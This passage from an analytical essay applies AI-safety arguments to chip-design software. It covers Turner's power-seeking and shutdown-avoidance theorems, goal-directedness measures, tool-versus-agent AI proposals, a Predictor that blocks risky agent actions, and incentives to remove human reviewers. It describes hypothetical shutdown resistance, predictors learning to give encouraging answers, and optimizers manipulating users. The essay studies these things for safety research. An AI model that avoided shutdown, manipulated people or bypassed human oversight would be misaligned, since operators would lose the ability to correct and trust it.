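*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about a related worry, that agents with very different goals would all try to keep control and avoid shutdown. The theorems assume a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a reward for each state and a policy that is optimal for those rewards. A state's power is how well an optimal agent could do from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. When the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the future counts fully, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3.

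The theorems compare how often each action is optimal when the rewards in any reward function are reassigned to the states in every possible way. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under some further conditions the first action is optimal in at least as many of these reassignments as the second. For example, suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either let itself be shut down permanently or settle permanently in any of three other states. If the four rewards differ, shutdown gets the highest one in a quarter of the reassignments, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other three quarters.

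Learned placers fit this framework because each state is a partial layout and each action is the choice of a grid square for the next macro, as in *See it to Place it* (2026). For example, a program might have to place two macros, A and B, each two squares wide, in a row of five squares. It places A first.

| Squares for A | Squares left for B | Finished layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3–4 or 4–5 | 2 |
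| 2–3 | 4–5 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 1–2 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 1–2 or 2–3 | 2 |

If we shuffle six different scores among the six finished layouts, the best layout has A at an end of the row in four out of six cases. An optimal placer therefore tends to "seek power" by placing A at an end first, which leaves more room for B.

This example does not include shutdown. We could add a state in which an engineer has stopped the run, but the placer's choice of squares would not change the chance of reaching it, so the same layout would still be best.

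An agent that can run commands is different because some commands affect whether its own process keeps running. A realistic model of its situation would include being stopped and ways to prevent it. But the theorems cover only optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The theorems also count every shuffle of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and still expect the main conclusions to generalize. The theorems are a good reason to test agents like Design Conductor for resistance to shutdown, but they do not predict the results.

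### Measuring a toy placer

Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness directly. A very small placer, which puts one cell into one of four slots in a row, can show how their methods work. The cell has to connect to a terminal, which is equally likely to be at the left or right end, so the wire is 0, 1, 2 or 3 units long. The program calls a scoring routine to get the wirelength for each slot and picks the slot with the shortest wire.

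MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, their measure is:

MEG = largest value over β of the average of [ln p<sub>β</sub>(choice) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

Here p<sub>β</sub> is the probability that an imaginary chooser would make the same choice as the system. When β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β rises it increasingly favors options that serve the goal. Using the best-fitting β allows for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse that goes toward cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

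The same calculation gives these results for the toy placer and two variants:

| How the program chooses | Goal we test for | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always the slot nearest the terminal | Short wire | 1.39 |
| Nearest slot 80% of the time, next slot 20% | Short wire | 0.85 |
| Always the leftmost slot | Short wire | 0 |
| Always the leftmost slot | Having the cell on the far left | 1.39 |
| Always the slot nearest the terminal | Keeping the computer switched on | 0 |

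The program that always picks the leftmost slot produces wires no shorter on average than random choice would, so it scores 0 for short wire. But it gets the highest possible score for having the cell on the far left. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any program that always responds the same way to the same input looks fully goal-directed if the goal can be a description of its own output. They also prove that the measure is always 0 for an outcome the system cannot influence. The last row is therefore 0, because the choice of slot does not affect the computer.

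A high score is not alarming in itself, because the maximum score rises with the number of choices. For 133 macros on a grid of 900 squares, the maximum is 133 × ln 900, or about 905. A perfect floorplanner could therefore score over a thousand times as high as the mouse while minimizing only wire length. Calculating its actual score would probably be impractical, since MacDermott and colleagues expect the method to become intractable for large problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other. That measure also depends on which two ways are chosen.

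Kenton and colleagues instead test whether a system's decisions change when its actions begin to have different effects. For the toy placer, the answer depends on what we count as part of the system.

| Inside the boundary | What we change outside it | What happens | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search alone | The scoring routine now favors long wires | The program picks the farthest slot | Yes |
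| The search and the scoring routine | In the real chip, long wires now work better than short ones | The program still picks the nearest slot | No |
| The search, the scoring routine and an attentive programmer | The same change in the chip | The programmer rewrites the routine, and the program picks the farthest slot | Yes |

All three answers correctly describe the same program. The search adapts to its score but not to the chip that the score is supposed to represent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether any system has agency depends on four choices the observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system's boundary is, what counts as the system causing its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting.

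Some boundaries suit a given purpose better than others. To find out whether a placer would work against its operators, we should draw the boundary so that the operators are outside it, then vary how they respond to the placer's layouts. The toy placer picks the same slot whether the operators accept the result, reject it or plan to delete the program afterwards.

A boundary can also be too narrow. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning in which one component, the actor, chooses actions using reward predictions from another, the critic. Only the critic responds directly to how actions affect the world. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world, although the two components together clearly are. AlphaChip's training is similarly divided between a network that chooses positions and one that predicts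 the final score.

### Four properties that can come apart

These arguments go wrong on chip design programs mostly when they assume that skill at optimization brings other abilities with it. It helps to consider separately how good a system's solutions are, how much of the world it models, what actions it can take, and how persistently it returns to a target after something goes wrong.

| System | Optimization power | World model | Range of actions | Persistence |
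|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing placer | High for cell positions | The netlist and the chip area | Moving cells | None beyond its fixed procedure |
| AlphaChip | High for macro positions | The netlist, plus patterns learned from earlier blocks | Placing macros | Keeps what it has learned, but starts each layout afresh |
| ORFS-agent | High for tool settings, with the help of statistical functions | Broad, from the language model's training | Choosing values for up to 12 settings | Hundreds of trials within one job |
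| Design Conductor | Modest without other tools | Broad, from the language model's training | Writing files, running programs, sending messages | Days, across many sessions |

Armstrong's plan requires a broad world model that includes the AI itself. The shutdown result applies only if some of the system's actions affect whether it keeps running. Soares's claim is about persistence. Of these, only learned search might result from training a strong optimizer on a narrow task, but an internal objective that extended beyond the layout would also require a broader world model.

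ORFS-agent shows that even a system built on a language model can have some of these properties without the others. If its model had a goal outside chip design, it could do very little to pursue that goal by choosing values for a few settings.

Combining the properties is also easy. Taken together, Design Conductor and the placement and routing programs it runs have all four. Design Conductor's developers gave the agent permission to run the placer, so the placer did not have to become an agent itself.

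## What the record implies for proposals to build only tool AI

A proposal to build only tool AI has to say which part of a system must remain a tool, because anyone can let an agent run a tool. Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have all made such proposals, and each would count something different as success in chip design.

### Tools by default

Karnofsky expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task, to arrive as a tool without anyone having to insist on it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of the relevant part of the 2012 essay, calls the tool "our default picture of how AGI will work." Nearly all software could already run as a tool, and it kept overtaking people in new fields. Karnofsky also suspected that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any,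 so programmers could leave out the code that carries them out.

Karnofsky answered two common objections. Some people thought a self-improving AI would inevitably become an agent. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a better tool. Others expected someone to build an agent in a race for power. He replied that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was security against reckless people.

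By this standard, chip design is a success for tool AI if programs propose layouts and engineers decide what to do with them. Routers and placers come close to meeting it, although their results often go straight to another program. But the prediction was about general AI, and the most general systems in chip design are language models, which now issue their own commands.

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced a shift in thinking about AI risk. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives the reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it hard to see how a program reached its answers. Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

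AlphaChip only partly supports these doubts. It learned through reinforcement learning and its reasoning is hard to read, but it outputs only macro positions, which engineers can measure.

### Services instead of a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services," a model in which general intelligence is a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One of these tasks is developing new services. Some services may be agents, but no single agent has to do everything.

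Design engineering is one of Drexler's test cases, because a system that discusses a client's aims, models the world and makes plans looks like the kind of AI that people worry about. Drexler divides the work among separate components:

- A conversational interface turns the client's wishes into a rough description.
- Another component turns the description into a formal specification.
- The core generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
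- A library stores earlier designs for reuse.

Other AI systems build and upgrade these components. No component has the task of improving itself or of steering the world in general. Off-task activity wastes resources, so Drexler expects strong optimization to remove it. In practice the work would be divided even more finely, because designing integrated circuits requires different methods from designing aircraft structures.

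If tool AI succeeded in chip design, the result would be a set of specialized programs, something to coordinate them, and people who choose the aims. The 2026 systems match much of this description. For example, when agents rewrote OpenROAD's placer, they improved a tool and left themselves unchanged. Drexler expected AI to speed up its own development in this way.

Design Conductor fits Drexler's scheme less well, because one agent system writes the specification, the design and most of the tests. In the scheme, different systems could criticize one another's work. Drexler also expected broad abilities to come from many specialized systems, but four years later granted that language models had put much of that breadth into a single system, and that this significantly weakened the argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services.

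### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting on it. One part generates theories that fit the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

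Bengio and colleagues set a stricter standard than Karnofsky does. They call a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and by the same reasoning a placer is goal-directed because it prefers short wires to long ones. The history of placement therefore supports a different claim in their paper, that people might safely operate narrow agents whose knowledge and actions are confined to one field. The closest thing to a Scientist AI in chip design is an equivalence checker or a timing analyzer, which answers a question about a circuit and is not optimized toward either answer.

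Bengio's research organization, LawZero, has since worked out the idea in more detail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that developers never reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. Suppose a Predictor estimates the chance that a layout will pass signoff. Its developers can compare its estimates with a fixed set of past results, but they must not select the version that led engineers to finish the most chips, because that version might have learned to give encouraging answers.

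Separate code that people can audit handles any actions. Before each action, this code gets the Predictor's estimate of the probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and recommends independent verification in addition to the Predictor. In chip design, the Predictor could estimate, before a command from Design Conductor ran, whether it would weaken a test. No system in this history works that way, though the clock-gating agents came fairly close, since their edits had to pass an equivalence check.

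Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized Predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are made up, and the paper does not measure R or C for a real system. It argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because training never rewards such answers.

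The proof doesn't cover the code that acts, and it doesn't stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. The 2025 paper explains how someone could do this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and having another program carry out the answers. Tallinn described almost the same two programs to Karnofsky in 2011.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in 2012, and much of his reply concerns the step in which the tool explains its result. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a move, but the basis for that move is a tree of billions of positions. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but no person could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted.

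Programmers could try to improve a tool AI's explanations by scoring it on how well people understand or like them. Yudkowsky warned that the AI would then be optimizing people's beliefs, which may be easier to change than the facts. Someone also has to turn an instruction like "Summarize this for the user" into a formula, and the formula might reward manipulation even though the instruction sounds harmless.

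Chip designers mostly avoided this problem by checking results instead of asking for explanations. The first designer to review one of IBM's synthesized circuits found the diagrams unreadable, and nobody can say why some of Princeton's radio structures work, but engineers could still test both. The cancer protein could be tested too, but that would take laboratory work and then patient trials, which would cover only a sample of the people who might take it.

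Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, and programmers have software consult people only when their advice is worth the delay. Chip design supports this view, because a placer's result goes to the router without human approval. But this did not make the placer dangerous, since it can still output only positions. Karnofsky overestimated how often a person would read the output, but he was closer to right about the safety of programs like these.

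A third argument was that a planner strong enough to be very useful would have to do original research. People needed decades of mathematics and new software to show that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves. A tool that beat such results would have to invent algorithms and write code, so it would contain much of the same machinery as an agent. Major improvements in chip placement also came from new algorithms. Until recently, programmers wrote these algorithms, and the programs that have begun to write them are agents.

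### Whether agents win economically

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents because agents are more valuable to their users and more intelligent. Branwen reasons that a driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Reviewing an AI's suggestions also takes people time, which becomes a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster.

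Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of this effect. If people account for a share h of the time and the rest of the work becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If a design takes ten days of computing and ten days of human review, h is one half, and the overall speedup cannot exceed 2 however large s becomes.

| Computing speed | Computing | Review | Total | Further speedup from dropping the review |
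|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 10 days | 20 days | 2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1 day | 10 days | 11 days | 11 times |
| 100 times as fast | 0.1 days | 10 days | 10.1 days | 101 times |

Better tools therefore increase the incentive to remove the reviewer. Verkor has already reached the point where human review is its main bottleneck.

The size of the incentive depends on where in the process people review the work. Drexler distinguishes participation, where people do some of the steps, from guidance, where they set aims and judge results, and monitoring, where they watch for trouble. Only participation has to slow the work down. Suppose a design needs 100 rounds, each with an hour of computing and an hour of review, or 200 hours in total. If computing became 100 times as fast, the design would still take 101 hours with a review in every round, but two hours with a single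 hour-long review at the end.

Manufacturing is the slow step at the end of a chip project, so skipping final approval saves little time. Suppose design takes 12 weeks, approval one week and manufacturing another 12. Skipping approval would shorten the project from 25 weeks to 24, or by 4%. If agents cut design to one week, skipping approval would save one week in 14, or about 7%, which is too little to justify risking an expensive set of masks.

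So Amdahl's law gives companies a strong reason to remove people from the repeated steps but only a weak one to remove them from the last step. This matches what happened in chip design. It also fits Drexler's prediction that people would keep making strategic decisions because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options.

The dates also support the economic claim. Chip companies wanted to do without scarce engineers long before they could. IBM turned to synthesis for a late project because it couldn't find enough designers, and DARPA was asking for layout with "no humans" in 2018. For decades the industry automated one task at a time because no program could read a manual, run a tool and work out why it had failed. Once language models could do this, all three large EDA companies began selling agents or announced that they would.

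*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same reasons why AI companies in general build agents: users want them and investors are excited about them. It adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. The chip industry's move to agents is good evidence for the commercial argument, but much weaker evidence for the claim about training, because EDA companies deliberately connected language models to their tools.

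Announcements also don't show how widely customers have adopted AI, and few participants in the 2026 Siemens survey had integrated it broadly into verification. The economic pressure is real, but it has not yet removed people from most projects.

### Whether agents think better

Branwen's second claim is that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. A program learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on each problem, and what experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, and became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that were not in those games.

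*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also gives a short proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can give its answer and take no other action. It therefore performs at least as well as the tool when actions are useless, and better when they help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act.

Current agents don't always stop when they should. ORFS-agent made unhelpful web searches in longer runs, and Design Conductor rechecked answers it already had.

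Branwen quotes a list by Google's Jeff Dean of places where learning could replace hand-written rules, including the physical placement of circuits and the many settings that programmers leave for users to adjust. Both ideas became products. Tuners that choose their own trials clearly beat default settings. For placement, AlphaChip learned from its own attempts, but on public designs its layouts usually used more wire than those from simulated annealing, which learns nothing from one circuit to the next.

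The best evidence for Branwen's argument comes from tasks that require deciding what to change. The agents that sped up the BOOM processor and the ones that saved power by clock gating succeeded partly by reorganizing the circuit, and a search over cell positions could not have found these improvements.

"Action" covers very different things in this argument, however. Many of Branwen's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine more closely. A router makes such a choice when it raises the penalty for a crowded region. A tuner also runs other programs, and Design Conductor can message people. A system may need to make internal choices to solve a problem well without needing to run other programs or message people. The BOOM agents could rewrite a whole processor, but could not read or alter the environment that scored it. The evidence that agents think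 better therefore supports letting them choose experiments, but has little bearing on whether they should have a company's bank details.

### Did agents replace the older optimizers?

So far, agents run the older programs much more often than they replace them. Design Conductor still calls a placer, and ORFS-agent uses statistical functions for much of its search.

Drexler can cite this as support for his argument that systems with broad abilities would coordinate narrower ones. Specialized systems are efficient, and a general system that did all their work internally would have to reproduce the same division of labor where nobody could see it. Branwen's proof predicts much the same arrangement, since an agent can match any tool by calling it.

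Agents did take over one job, the engineer's work of running the tools, and this favors Branwen's view. Companies are replacing the person who read the placer's report and chose the next command, although nobody replaced the placer itself for lacking agency. Karnofsky's picture of tool AI therefore still holds for most of the components, but not for the system as a whole.

Karnofsky said in 2011 that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting." Connecting a language model to chip design software is now both easy and tempting, and Hsu did it cheaply on one workstation. Every EDA program in that project would pass as a tool if tested individually, so a useful rule permitting only tools would also have to cover the connections and permissions between programs.

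Bengio's proposal allows for this, since it assumes that people will build agents anyway and offers a way to supervise them. But that supervision also works only if someone installs it. A developer in a hurry could connect the agent directly to the tools and leave out the Predictor. If the Predictor is slow, the developer has a motive to do so, because by Amdahl's law a slow step limits how fast the whole process can run.

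### How far chip design is a guide to other fields

Several features of chip design make it easy to keep optimizers under control. The work takes place in files that engineers can discard. A netlist has an exact meaning, so a program can prove that two versions do the same thing. The quality of a layout doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to it. And nothing irreversible happens until a company pays for masks. Other fields lack some or all of these features.

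| Field | Where mistakes first do harm | How people check the result | Pause before the final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | In files, until manufacture | Proof for logic, calculation for timing | Long, because manufacture is expensive |
| Ordinary software | In files, until release | Mostly tests, sometimes proof | Often short, because release is cheap |
| High-frequency trading | In the market | Profits and losses afterward | None for each trade |
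| Video recommendation | In what people watch | Viewers' later behavior | None for each suggestion |
| Biomedical research | In laboratories and patients | Experiments and trials | Long, because of laws and ethics rules |

Trading is close to the worst case for keeping people involved. A firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't, and when a program fails, losses can mount before anyone understands the fault. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example.

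Video recommendation shows why limiting a program's outputs may not limit its influence on people. YouTube replaced a program that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its suggestions. According to a talk that Branwen quotes, the change was the site's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years, and the new program could "lead the users toward a different state." Its output was still a list of videos, which looks as harmless as a list of coordinates. But its training score depended on what users did next, so it could raise that score by changing them.

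Drexler's case of biomedical research is more encouraging. He argues that this research consists of many separate tasks, and that law and professional rules already require human oversight of the dangerous ones. He is replying to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people to use as test subjects. The pause before the final step comes from these rules rather than from the price of masks, as it does in chip design. Other fields could create such a pause deliberately, although a competitor would have more to gain by skipping it than a chip company has.

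Broad knowledge makes it harder to generalize from chip design tools to general tool AI. General tool AI would need to understand people and institutions, whereas a placer is safe partly because it models only the chip. The long record of placers and routers is therefore very weak evidence about whether a program that can predict its users would stay disinterested. Drexler argues that a narrow task can keep even a knowledgeable system focused, and points to translation, which benefits from wide knowledge of the world but has no formal definition of success. ORFS-agent is a closer precedent than any placer, because it uses a language model with broad knowledge but lets it adjust only a short list of settings. But it dates only from 2025, and its users weren't testing whether it would look for a way around those limits.

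Formal proof could supply stronger checks for ordinary software, but it has been extremely slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. AI may reduce that labor, and the agents that edited OpenROAD already had to submit some of their changes with a property for a proof checker to confirm. If proofs took less work, ordinary software could have something like the equivalence check that made synthesis trustworthy, and people could accept an agent's code without trusting the agent.

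A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A program can be free of memory errors and still do the wrong job, just as a netlist can match faulty RTL. Chip design is therefore a better guide to tasks whose results people can verify than to open-ended ones. Most of its successes came from tasks that people had already made precise, and decisions about what a product should do or whether a policy is fair may never be made that precise.
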